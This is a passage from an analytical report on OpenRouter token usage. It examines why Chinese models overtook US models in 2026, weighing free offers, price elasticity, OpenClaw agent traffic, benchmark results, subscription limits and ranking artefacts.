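Free variants don't explain the Chinese lead in the spring either. Step 3.5 Flash had 1.53 trillion tokens on the late-March leaderboard. Subtracting that from the Chinese total of 7.36 trillion for 16–22 March leaves 5.83 trillion, above the US total of 3.54 trillion. For the first week of April, removing both versions of Qwen3.6 Plus leaves 6.72 trillion Chinese tokens, compared with 3.03 trillion for US models.

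Later free offers were larger. Sinolytics attributed a rise of about 150% in OpenRouter's weekly tokens to free access to Tencent's Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia. In late October, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash accounted for 90% of that model's tokens. A country's total can therefore include trillions of tokens that nobody paid the developer for.

Free access can also change who uses a model. OpenRouter's study found that until late November 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the use of models from xAI, the American developer of Grok. Role-play and other uses then grew sharply, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free.

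### How much customers respond to price

Economists measure price sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Three studies of OpenRouter give very different estimates, mainly because they compare different choices.

| Study | Comparison | Extra use that goes with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, whatever their quality | 0.5–0.7% |
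| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | About 7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different hosts of the same model | Slightly over 10% |

Customers may care about price despite the first result. Better models usually cost more, so a simple comparison of prices and use doesn't separate the appeal of a low price from the appeal of quality.

Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by following daily price changes among hosts of the same model. Their result of just over 1 applies to the choice of host, which OpenRouter partly makes itself through default routing that takes price into account. The result is weaker evidence about whether a customer would leave Claude for M2.5.

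The estimate by Zhang and colleagues is the most relevant to that decision. Their main model covers February 2024 to May 2026 and adjusts for capability, speed and other features. It implies that an AI model priced at an eighteenth of an otherwise similar rival's price gets about 7.3 times as many tokens (18 to the power of 0.69, the price elasticity), but brings in only 41% as much money. Because the elasticity is below 1, the cheaper model leads in tokens but trails in spending, as in February.

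Capability affects a model's share much more than price does. An increase of one standard deviation in capability, measured across all priced models, multiplies a model's share by about 15. A model priced 18 times higher than another can offset the difference by being 0.73 standard deviations more capable. Customers care most about capability in programming, which makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use.

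These estimates come from comparing models at the prices developers set, not from an experiment. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, customers are more sensitive to price than an elasticity of 0.7 suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that an elasticity below 1 is incompatible with their model of profitable pricing, in which a developer would respond by charging more. Their study does not establish how customers respond to a price of zero.

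MiniMax's own prices suggest that a low price alone was not enough. M2, released in October 2025, had the same list price as M2.5 ($0.30 and $1.20), according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, yet M2.5 was used far more. By the time of M2.5, MiniMax had a better coding model, a free promotion and more customers running agents.

### What the volume earned

At list prices, M2.5's 4.55 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in February would have cost customers $1.8 million if there were nine input tokens for every output token. If the ratio were 50 to 1 and 80% of input were cached, the cost would have been about $480,000. MiniMax earned money only from paid use on its own servers.

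GLM-5 probably earned roughly as much as M2.5 from about a third as many tokens. On the 22 February leaderboard, GLM-5 had 0.95 trillion tokens for the week and M2.5 had 2.83 trillion. At the developers' list prices, those tokens would cost $1.2 million and $1.1 million respectively. GLM-5's figure would be somewhat lower if it accounted for hosts that charged less than Z.ai. Neither estimate includes direct sales or subscriptions, such as Z.ai's coding plans at $27 to $216 per quarter.

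In November, the leading Chinese models processed nearly six times as many tokens as the leading US models. Yicai Global reported that Chinese developers were still struggling to turn their growing traffic into revenue because foreign models remained highly competitive for valuable paid work.

OpenRouter has the same problem because it charges a percentage fee. With nine input tokens for each output token and no caching, a trillion tokens on Opus 4.6 cost $7 million, so the 5.5% fee brings in $385,000. The same number of tokens on M2.5 brings in about $21,000. OpenRouter's income still grew, from an estimated $50 million a year in March to $140 million in July, according to Asplund. Asplund also reported that the payments company Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion.

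Asplund says cheap Chinese models cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60%, but the other figures in the same article don't support a fall that large since March. Revenue grew 2.8-fold between March and July, while token volume nearly tripled to about 250 trillion a month. Based on the weekly totals for March, OpenRouter earned about 4.7 cents per million tokens in both months. The 60% fall may be measured from an earlier date, or it may describe the lower fee on a typical Chinese token rather than the platform's average.

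## Separating out agent traffic: OpenClaw in March 2026

Low prices matter most to people whose software uses a lot of tokens, and in March 2026 much of that software was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In the week of 16–22 March, OpenClaw accounted for about 5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which was a quarter of the platform's total and more than Chinese models' lead over US models that week. According to reports from China, Chinese models also took the top places on an OpenClaw leaderboard. That leaderboard ranked models by use, and the model in first place did poorly in a separate test of whether OpenClaw finished its tasks.

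### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A language model retains no information between calls, so an agent normally sends the whole history of the task with each call. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a customer's payment failed and draft a reply. The agent's instructions, tool list and the request total 10,000 tokens.

1. The agent sends those 10,000 tokens. The model answers with a 200-token command to search the mailbox.
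2. The agent runs the search, which returns 1,800 tokens of results. It adds the command and the results to the history and sends all 12,000 tokens.
3. The model asks to open one of the emails. The agent adds another 2,000 tokens and sends 14,000.
4. The task continues in this way until the twentieth call, which sends 48,000 tokens.

The starting text accounts for 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 input tokens, and the growing history adds 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 380,000. The model's twenty short answers add 4,000, for a total of 584,000. A chat question of 100 tokens with a 400-token answer uses 500, so the agent's task uses nearly 1,200 times as many.

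Most of this input is repetition, since the finished history contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. Doubling the steps from 20 to 40 multiplies the input by 3.4, to 1.96 million tokens. Some agents limit this growth by summarizing older steps.

*A benchmark for OpenClaw agents* (2026) shows the same pattern in practice. Its top-ranked model used 74.3 million tokens, of which 63.4 million were repeated input read from a cache and only 0.5 million were output. Repeated input was 85% of the total, close to the 91% in the example above.

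### What OpenClaw is and how it spread

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. It can manage files, browse the web and run commands around the clock. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it. The program was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot.

OpenClaw's first code dates from 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). By mid-February 2026 the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Interest in the agent also raised hardware prices. a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that Mac minis, a popular choice for running it, had become about 15% more expensive on Amazon within weeks.

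OpenClaw users choose the model themselves. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains that they select OpenRouter during setup and then enter any model's name in a settings file. They can instead enter "openrouter/auto" to let OpenRouter choose a model for each request.

### OpenClaw's share of the traffic

OpenRouter publishes a list of the largest apps that agree to public tracking, and OpenClaw was already first on 7 February. Archived copies of the list give a single figure for each app without a time period, but it almost certainly covers one day. On 23 March, OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) listed OpenClaw with 671 billion tokens in this ranking and 4.97 trillion for the week, an average of 710 billion a day.

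The table compares the daily figures with the platform's daily average around the same time. The platform total for the week of 22 February is missing, so that row uses the week before.

| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw (billion tokens a day) | Platform average (billion tokens a day) | OpenClaw's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 140 | about 1,530 | 9% |
| 22 February | 291 | about 1,990 | 15% |
| 23 March | 671 | about 2,910 | 23% |
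| 3 April | 822 | about 3,860 | 21% |

Two published estimates are close to these shares. a16z put OpenClaw at about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens in February, after two weeks of rapid growth, and noted that most of OpenClaw's tokens went to open-weight models. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) cited analysts who put the peak at about 20%. The weekly figure suggests a slightly higher peak, since 4.97 trillion is 24% of the 20.4 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed on 16–22 March.

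OpenClaw also accounted for nearly three-fifths of the platform's growth at that time. Its weekly volume rose by 2.1 trillion tokens, or 71%, from about 2.9 trillion, while the platform grew by about 3.5 trillion.

Other agents used far fewer tokens. On the 23 March list, the coding agents Kilo Code, Claude Code and Cline used 176, 66 and 60 billion tokens a day. Together with OpenClaw, they accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens.

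### Whether the Chinese lead depended on OpenClaw

OpenRouter's archived lists don't show how OpenClaw's tokens were divided between Chinese and US models in February and March. The closest available figures are from December, when Chinese models accounted for at least 77% of OpenClaw's tokens. The next table is therefore based on an assumed split of 80% Chinese and 20% US, and also shows the extreme case where every OpenClaw token went to a Chinese model. Amounts are in trillions of tokens, and a minus sign means US models would have led.

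| Week in 2026 | Published Chinese lead | OpenClaw tokens | Lead without OpenClaw, 80% Chinese | Lead without OpenClaw, 100% Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 1.18 | about 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 9–15 March | 1.40 | about 2.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| 16–22 March | 3.82 | 5.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 30 March–5 April | 9.93 | about 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The OpenClaw volume in the first row is the average of the daily figures for 7 and 22 February, multiplied by seven. The calculation overstates OpenClaw's effect because some of its tokens went to models outside the top nine, which the published totals exclude.

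OpenClaw could therefore account for most or all of the Chinese lead until the third week of March. By the start of April it couldn't, even if its users had chosen only Chinese models.

By December, OpenClaw hardly affected the totals. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* showed 10.5 trillion tokens on 4 December. This was evidently a monthly figure, since the app had already processed 13.7 trillion in the month to 23 March. The December figure was just over 1% of the platform's traffic at November's rate, and OpenClaw had dropped to ninth place among apps. Its users still preferred Chinese models. StepFun's Step 5 Preview ranked first with 3.03 trillion tokens, and the highest-ranked US model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was sixth with 0.35 trillion.

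### The leaderboard that Chinese models swept

City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (13 March 2026) gives the clearest version of the leaderboard story. It reported that three Chinese models led the OpenClaw leaderboard, with Step 3.5 Flash first, Kimi K2.5 second and MiniMax M2.5 third. It gave no token counts or scores, and it called OpenClaw a "testing ground", which suggests that the models had won a test.

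The ranking was almost certainly OpenRouter's list of the models that OpenClaw users call most. On 6 March, GMT8 Press' *Step 3.5 Flash jumped to the top of the OpenClaw rankings* (2026) reported that the model led for two days by "invocation volume", meaning how much it was used. The Product Hunt page *Step 3.5 Flash* described the measure more precisely as daily OpenClaw token consumption on OpenRouter. On 23 March, the Chinese business outlet Jiemian News carried StepFun's announcement that its model was first on OpenRouter's monthly list for OpenClaw, again by call volume.

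StepFun also claimed that Step 3.5 Flash was first on OpenRouter's overall weekly list, although Lv ranked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro ahead of it for 16–22 March. Both could be right, because part of MiMo-V2-Pro's traffic that week came under its test name, Hunter Alpha, and a list that counted the two names separately could have put Step 3.5 Flash first.

Token figures for the OpenClaw list are scarce. A forum comment on Brian Lovin's website gives 3.5 trillion tokens for Step 3.5 Flash, 2.5 trillion for Z.ai's GLM-5 Turbo and about 1 trillion for Claude Sonnet in fifth place. The commenter doesn't name the list, but OpenClaw's monthly one fits best, because other models were well ahead of Step 3.5 Flash on OpenRouter as a whole. If that is the right list, the sweep covered the first three places, and at least one US model was in the top five soon afterwards.

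City News Service also reported that Chinese models processed 4.2 trillion tokens in the week ending 8 March, a figure missing from other accounts. This was up 35% from the previous week and more than the total for US models. The previous week's total must therefore have been about 3.1 trillion, down sharply from 5.16 trillion in the week of 16–22 February. This fits the other evidence that US models briefly regained the lead.

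### Use compared with success

OpenRouter says its OpenClaw ranking reflects "adoption, not model quality". A model can reach first place because it is good, cheap or free, or because a few users run it all day. Failed attempts at a task also add to a model's token count.

PinchBench, a test by the coding-tool company Kilo Code, instead measures how well models complete tasks. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* explains that each model attempts the same 23 tasks in OpenClaw, such as sorting emails by urgency, creating a calendar entry or recalling a fact in a later session. Software checks results that have a definite answer, such as whether a file exists. Claude Opus grades qualities such as the writing in a blog post, and some tasks use both methods.

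US models led PinchBench in all the results published around that time. SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks*, probably the earliest list, has Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview first with 95.1%, followed by MiniMax M2.1 with 93.6% and Kimi K2.5 with 93.4%. A launch post on Product Hunt named OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the leader. By 25 March, according to AIToolly, the top five were as follows.

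| Model | Country | Best score (%) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 93.3 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 90.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 90.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | China | 89.1 | 80.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 89.0 | 82.5 |

Kimi K2.5 was near the top of both rankings, but Step 3.5 Flash, the most used model, was not in PinchBench's top five.

The differences within PinchBench's top five are too small to mean much. One task out of 23 is worth 4.3 percentage points, the same as the gap between first and fifth place. When models are ranked by average score, M2.7 rises to second, 0.4 points behind Opus. The grading may also favor Claude, since a Claude model judges some of the work.

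The test had more basic flaws, which Kilo Code later acknowledged in *PinchBench 2.0 is here*. The first version ranked models by their average over completed tasks, so a run of one easy task scoring 100% would beat a full run scoring 94.8%. Grading sometimes began before the record of a task was complete, which produced wrong scores. Most models failed one nearly impossible task almost every time. Kilo Code fixed these problems and increased the number of tasks to 148.

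The other OpenClaw benchmark is harder, and Step 3.5 Flash did badly on it. The model's profile, *Step 3.5 Flash*, shows that it passed 19 of 102 tasks in early April. It succeeded in all three attempts on only 14.7% of tasks, compared with 49.6% for the top-ranked model. Neither benchmark supports the idea that OpenClaw users chose Step 3.5 Flash because it did the work best.

### Price, quality and default settings

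The 20-step task described above would cost $3.00 on Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices and $0.18 on MiniMax M2.5. If the provider reads all the repeated text from a cache, the costs fall to about $0.61 and $0.04. At ten such tasks a day, that is $182 a month on Claude or $11 on MiniMax, before any charge for storing text in the cache. The difference is much more noticeable with an agent that runs all day than on a single chat question.

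These amounts assume that both models finish the job in 20 steps. A weaker model can lose its price advantage if it fails too many tasks, as Step 3.5 Flash did on the harder benchmark. Its complete run cost $9.01, compared with $11.76 for the top-ranked model. But if both models were given the same 102 tasks, Step 3.5 Flash cost about $0.60 for each task it solved in all three attempts, compared with about $0.23 for the top-ranked model.

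On OpenRouter, however, Step 3.5 Flash had a free variant, which OpenRouter's *StepFun* (2026) dates to 29 January. A low success rate matters much less when each attempt is free, especially for routine jobs that the user can easily repeat. Free access is therefore the best explanation for the model's first place.

The free price doesn't explain the timing, because StepFun's model had been free for about five weeks before it led the OpenClaw list. GMT8 Press linked the rise to 4 March, when StepFun published versions of the model from earlier stages of training, along with its training software. Few OpenClaw users would need these, but the release brought the model publicity while OpenClaw was growing fast. According to the Product Hunt page, users could plug the model into OpenClaw using OpenRouter's free quota.

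Quality is a better explanation for the two models behind it. An agent needs a model that writes tool commands in the correct format, since one broken command can make the remaining steps fail. Kimi K2.5's PinchBench result shows that it could do this nearly as well as the best US models. Willison reported that M2.5 came third in an independent test of coding agents in February, which gave every model the same instructions. It finished behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three more Chinese models made the top ten.

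But Gemini 3 Flash, an American model, beat the Chinese models in both tests and cost only about twice as much as M2.5. So Chinese models must have been popular in OpenClaw partly because of their very low prices and free offers, as well as their quality.

Default settings probably mattered little. In its setup instructions, OpenRouter tells users to name a model and doesn't recommend a Chinese one. The automatic option could have sent some traffic to Chinese models, but OpenRouter doesn't report how many OpenClaw users chose it.

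### Limits on flat-rate subscriptions

US companies also made their models more expensive to use with OpenClaw. A Claude subscription costs a fixed amount per month, while API access is billed by the token. Tools such as OpenCode let subscribers use their flat-rate plans for automated work by imitating Anthropic's coding program, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic began to block this in January and gave technical instability as the main reason.

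| Date in 2026 | Change | Position of Chinese models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Anthropic blocks subscription logins in OpenCode, Clawdbot and other outside tools | A month before their first lead |
| 12–14 February | Google restricts accounts of AI Ultra subscribers who used Gemini through OpenClaw | First week in the lead |
| 17–20 February | Anthropic's new terms limit subscription logins to Claude.ai and Claude Code | Second week in the lead |
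| 4 April | Anthropic stops covering OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions | Fifth week of their second run |
| By 14 May | Anthropic allows outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit | Ahead since 27 April |

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the January block as it happened, and the timeline *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* gives dates for the two February changes. For April, TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an Anthropic email with a start date of 4 April, while The Decoder (2026) gives 5 April. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported the May change.

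The April change received the most attention, but it came too late to explain the Chinese lead in February or March. No lasting rise in the use of Chinese models followed it. US models were ahead again within two weeks, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus had dropped out of the top nine.

The January block came early enough that it could have increased M2.5's usage. Subscribers who lost flat-rate access had to pay by the token, which made M2.5's low price much more attractive. However, Anthropic told customers in an April email that they would "no longer" be able to use their subscriptions with OpenClaw, so many evidently still could until then. The earlier rules must have been incompletely enforced, which limits how much they could have contributed to M2.5's usage.

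Subscribers who left Claude because of the block could also move to another American model, GPT, and keep paying a flat rate. OpenAI worked with OpenCode in January to let people use their ChatGPT plans there, and extended this to more tools in February.

Subscriptions probably affected the OpenClaw ranking more directly. When OpenClaw uses a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, its requests bypass OpenRouter, so the ranking leaves out some of the heaviest users of US models. It shows what people chose when they paid by the token or used a free model, which is where Chinese models had their largest price advantage.

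### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster" in China, became very popular there in March. By 13 March, its use in China had passed that in the United States, according to Torre News' *Lobster buffet* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that some local governments were offering grants for projects based on it. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Tencent had launched ClawBot, which lets users of its messaging app WeChat message OpenClaw instructions as they would a contact. Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and others released similar products within weeks, and the online retailer JD.com reported that its token calls had risen by 455% in a week, according to Li.

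In early February, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks.

It is unclear how much the Chinese boom added to OpenRouter's totals. Mainland accounts paid for only about 6% of the platform's tokens in 2025, and Chinese users could get Chinese models directly from Tencent, Alibaba or the developers. The share may have risen in March, but OpenRouter hasn't published a breakdown of OpenClaw's traffic by country.

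## Checking whether US models lost use or only share

Agents and low prices brought so much new traffic to OpenRouter that a US model could fall down the rankings while its use barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second on OpenRouter's seven-day leaderboard on 22 December 2025, with 440 billion tokens, and tenth on 22 February 2026, with 437 billion. Of the four largest US developers, only xAI clearly lost volume between November and April, and much of its loss came before use of Chinese models surged.

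### Rank, share and volume

Reports of the overtaking often confuse a model's rank, its share of the platform's total tokens and its own token volume. These can move in different directions, as they did for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which was still second in late February, with about 997 billion tokens by CGTN's count. By 8 April it was tenth on OpenRouter's leaderboard.

| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7 February | 8 April |
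|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2nd | 10th |
| Approximate share of platform total | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Tokens in seven days (billion) | 796 | 977 |

The model lost eight places and half its share while its volume grew by 23%.

National totals are harder to interpret because they include only the top nine models. Between the weeks of 16–22 March and 30 March–5 April, the best-placed US model fell from fifth to seventh, and the combined share of US models in the top nine fell from 17% to 11% of the platform total. Their combined volume fell 14%, from 3.54 to 3.03 trillion tokens, but nearly all of that drop came from Gemini 2.5 Flash leaving the top nine, which moved its roughly half a trillion tokens from the US total to Others. Lv lists four US models for the March week: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three together had 3.03 trillion tokens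 on the 8 April leaderboard, the same as the published US total, and their volumes had barely changed since late March.

The country with the top-ranked model also doesn't necessarily lead in total tokens. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led OpenRouter's leaderboard with 17.4 trillion tokens, but the seven Chinese models in the top nine totaled 61.1 trillion, compared with 20.8 trillion for the two US models.

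### Which US models left the top nine

The next table shows token usage, in billions, for the leading Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI models across OpenRouter's seven-day leaderboards, with ranks in brackets. A dash means the model was outside the top ten.

| Model | 22 Dec | 28 Jan | 7 Feb | 22 Feb | 3 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 440 (2) | 385 (6) | 415 (5) | 437 (10) | – |
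| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | – | 545 (2) | 796 (2) | 838 (4) | 979 (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 183 (8) | 281 (9) | 321 (9) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 185 (7) | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 4.6 in April | 417 (3) | 720 (1) | 711 (3) | 549 (8) | 1,010 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 from 22 Feb | 209 (5) | 340 (7) | 403 (7) | 628 (7) | 1,020 (6) |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 215 (4) | 253 (10) | – | – | – |
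| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | 518 (1) | 526 (3) | 322 (8) | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 164 (10) | 303 (8) | 315 (10) | 644 (6) | 820 (10) |
| Volume of the ninth-placed model | 171 | 281 | 321 | 444 | 900 |
| All US models in the top nine | 2,167 | 3,100 | 2,968 | 3,103 | 3,009 |

Most of the departures happened because the volume needed for ninth place grew more than fivefold in just over three months, so a model had to grow quickly to stay on the chart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more tokens on OpenRouter's January leaderboard, where it ranked tenth, than in December, when it ranked fourth. Grok 4.1 Fast had five times its December volume on 3 April but was still outside the top nine.

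Total usage of the US models in the top nine hardly changed between late January and early April, but it came from seven models in January and only three in April. The flat total can look like stagnation, even though average usage per model rose from about 0.44 to 1.0 trillion tokens.

Grok Code Fast 1's volume, by contrast, fell by 39% in the ten days before 7 February, and the model was outside the top ten by 22 February. Gemini 2.0 Flash's volume had also been declining when it left the top ten. It had 149 billion tokens on OpenRouter's 5 January leaderboard, 19% fewer than two weeks before, although most of the leading US models dipped over the holidays.

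### xAI's earlier fall

In late November 2025, xAI was the largest developer on the platform, with 28.6% of tokens in the market-share chart of OpenRouter (2025). By 22 December its share was 13.6%. Grok Code Fast 1 accounted for much of the loss. It had about 1.02 trillion tokens in a November chart, almost certainly OpenRouter's programming chart, and 518 billion on the December leaderboard.

The end of free access is a plausible but unproven cause of xAI's sudden decline. Part of xAI's traffic was certainly free. Aigazine reported 222 billion tokens for the free variant of Grok 4.1 Fast in November and 496 billion for the standard one. In December, the free variant was not in the top ten, but the standard variant had also fallen by two-thirds, to 164 billion, so the loss of the free variant can't fully explain the decline. The rankings also don't record promotions inside coding tools,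 which may have mattered more for Grok Code Fast 1.

xAI's share had already halved seven weeks before Chinese models first took the lead, and before Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 or MiniMax M2.5 was publicly released.

### How a new version can hide a developer's traffic

OpenRouter ranks each version of a model separately, so a successful release can make its developer's usage appear to fall. Suppose a model needs 0.50 trillion tokens a week to rank ninth, and a developer has one model with 0.90 trillion. If the developer releases a new version and half the usage moves to it, each version has 0.45 trillion tokens and both are counted under Others. The developer's visible volume falls from 0.90 trillion to zero, although its total usage has not changed.

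Something similar happened to Claude Sonnet in February. On OpenRouter's leaderboard of 25 February, Sonnet 4.5 was eighth with 509 billion tokens and the new Sonnet 4.6 was tenth with 448 billion. Their combined 957 billion would have put Sonnet second, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 912 billion. A sum of the top nine models counted only Sonnet 4.5.

The split also affected the comparison between the two countries. The four Chinese models in the top nine had 4.53 trillion tokens over those seven days, and the five US models had 3.25 trillion. Counting the two Sonnets as one model raises the US total to 3.70 trillion and cuts the Chinese lead from 1.28 to 0.83 trillion. About a third of the lead therefore came from OpenRouter listing the two Sonnet versions separately.

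The effect was short-lived. By early April, Sonnet 4.6 had 1.01 trillion tokens on its own, and Sonnet 4.5 was outside the top ten. Chinese developers' traffic also splits between versions, as it did when Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha became MiMo-V2-Pro. The split distorts the sums only when one version falls below ninth place.

### Checking against totals by developer

Developer totals avoid this problem. The table compares the shares in OpenRouter's November chart with those in Codesota's data for the four weeks to mid-April. Each November volume is the developer's share multiplied by the 7.18 trillion tokens that Yicai Global gives for the whole platform in one week of late November 2025. Each spring volume is Codesota's total for the developer divided by four. The spring volumes are minimums because the last week was incomplete.

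| Developer | Share, Nov 2025 (%) | Share, spring 2026 (%) | Weekly tokens, Nov 2025 (trillion) | Weekly tokens, spring 2026 (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 28.6 | at least 1.0 | about 2.1 | probably under 1.4 |
| Google | 19.6 | 13.3 | about 1.4 | at least 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 13.2 | 12.3 | about 0.9 | at least 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 9.5 | 9.8 | about 0.7 | at least 1.9 |

Google's volume grew by at least 80% in under five months, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's grew by at least 150%. OpenAI also gained a little share, although it had no model in the top nine in the weeks for which the US models are known. Its 1.9 trillion tokens a week must have come from several models, each too small to be listed in the chart, so the largest US models missing from the published sums were probably OpenAI's.

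The spring figure for xAI is incomplete because Codesota counts a developer only in weeks when it was among the top nine. Codesota's total for xAI over the four weeks is 0.74 trillion tokens, less than Grok 4.1 Fast alone had on OpenRouter's 3 April leaderboard. In the weeks when xAI was missing, it was probably smaller than StepFun, whose main model had about 1.4 trillion tokens. Even that upper limit is well below xAI's November volume.

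The four companies' combined share fell from 71% to between 36% and 42%, and xAI accounts for more than three-quarters of the fall. Anthropic's share hardly changed when measured from November. Codesota describes a "relative collapse" of both Google and Anthropic because it starts in April 2025, when Google had 37.0% of tokens and Anthropic had 24.7%.

US developers also kept most of the spending. Codesota estimates that the same four received 78% of it in the spring, including 46.3% for Anthropic alone. Its price assumptions are too high. They imply spending of about $40 million a week across the platform, more than twice what OpenRouter's estimated fee income suggests. The shares are more reliable than the dollar amounts if the error is similar for each developer.

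### Testing the word "displacement"

If customers moved work from US models to Chinese ones, US volume should have fallen, or at least grown less than it otherwise would have. Whether it fell is easy to check. In the week of 9–15 February, when Chinese models took the lead, use of all other models on OpenRouter grew by 1.36 trillion tokens (the platform's total growth minus the Chinese gain).

The published US sum did fall 8% the following week, from 2.94 to 2.70 trillion tokens, but the drop may come from how the models were counted. On OpenRouter's leaderboard of 22 February, the Google, Anthropic and xAI models in the top nine add up to 2.66 trillion, close to the published total. The American model Trinity Large Preview was ninth with another 0.44 trillion, so National Business Daily probably left it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tenth, with only 7 billion fewer tokens. If it had been ninth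 a week earlier, its replacement by the uncounted Trinity would have lowered the US sum by more than the reported fall. If the newspaper left Trinity out of both weeks, the fall was real, but both totals were too low. In either case, the US sum was back up to 3.29 trillion by the week of 9–15 March.

Some users probably switched from US models to Chinese ones. Grok Code Fast 1 lost 204 billion tokens between 28 January and 7 February, just as the newly released Kimi K2.5 reached 856 billion tokens on OpenRouter's leaderboard. Both models were popular for coding. But Xiaomi's free MiMo-V2-Flash lost at least 144 billion tokens over the same ten days, so any users Kimi attracted didn't come only from US models.

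Later figures rule out displacement in the sense of an overall decline in US use.

| Top-nine sums and platform total (trillion tokens) | 9–15 February | 16–22 November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US models | 2.94 | 19.21 | 6.5 times |
| Chinese models | 4.12 | 111.16 | 27 times |
| Others | 6.89 | 79.63 | 12 times |
| Platform total | 13.95 | 210 | 15 times |

The visible US share fell from 21% to 9% over this period. If it had stayed at 21%, US models would have processed about 44 trillion tokens in the November week, 25 trillion more than they did. At most, then, 25 trillion tokens were displaced from US models. The true figure is surely lower, because many of the extra tokens came from agents running on free or very cheap models, and their owners would have run them less at US prices.

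The US sum still depends heavily on single models. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra accounts for most of the sum's 32% fall (6.7 trillion tokens) in the week of 2–8 November. The model had 5.49 trillion tokens on OpenRouter's late-October leaderboard but was outside the top ten in early November, when the tenth-placed model had 4.39 trillion. Nemotron could therefore still have had up to 4.39 trillion tokens, counted under Others, in which case the true US fall was as little as 2.3 trillion, or 11%. Two weeks later, the top nine again included three US models, and the US sum had risen by almost 30% in a week. Part of that rise may also be due to Nemotron or another model returning to the chart.

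OpenAI's Luna models are a better candidate for real displacement. GPT-5.6 Luna had 17.4 trillion tokens in mid-September. By early November, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, had 7.1 trillion and the older version had less than 4.39 trillion. Their combined volume was at least a third lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's in September, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had grown to 55.4 trillion within weeks of its release. But OpenAI's total requests rose slightly in the early November week, while GPT-6 Luna's tokens fell by 23%. Customers may have moved their longest jobs to DeepSeek and kept the short ones at OpenAI, but they may equally have moved the long jobs to another OpenAI model.

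### Customers who left OpenRouter

When a customer moves from OpenRouter to Anthropic's own API, their usage disappears from OpenRouter's rankings, just as it would if they stopped using Claude. OpenRouter's totals also don't show whether a customer who stopped using Grok through OpenRouter switched to Kimi, moved to xAI's own API or didn't replace it.

Such departures may be more common among users of expensive US models. A company that spends $50,000 a month on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter pays about $2,750 in fees, which it could avoid by buying directly from Anthropic. The fee for the same number of tokens on MiniMax M2.5 would be $154, and M2.5 customers also benefit more from OpenRouter's choice of competing hosts. If heavy users leave for this reason, the rankings will increasingly understate the use of US models as those users' usage grows. Subscription limits could have the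 opposite effect if they lead developers to pay for Claude by the token on OpenRouter.

Usage of Anthropic's models in the top ten rose from 1.11 trillion tokens on 7 February to 2.03 trillion on 3 April, so new customers and heavier use more than replaced any usage that moved from OpenRouter to Anthropic's own API. xAI's volume fell, and departing customers could account for some or all of the loss. OpenRouter's account records would show which customers stopped using Grok and whether they switched to another model on the platform. Identifying those who went to xAI directly would require matching those accounts with xAI's own customer records.

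## Comparing OpenRouter with other measures of AI use

OpenRouter processed 20.4 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 March 2026. That month, the head of China's National Data Administration announced that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, which is equivalent to OpenRouter's weekly total about every three and a half hours. Most AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, so its rankings describe AI use in general only if its customers choose models much as other people do. Outside China, OpenRouter's customers seem to choose Chinese models more often than other users do, though some of the difference may be because the data on other users are older.

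### OpenRouter's size

Yang collected the volumes in the next table from sources outside OpenRouter, and they date from 2025 and early 2026. Doubao is the main model family of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

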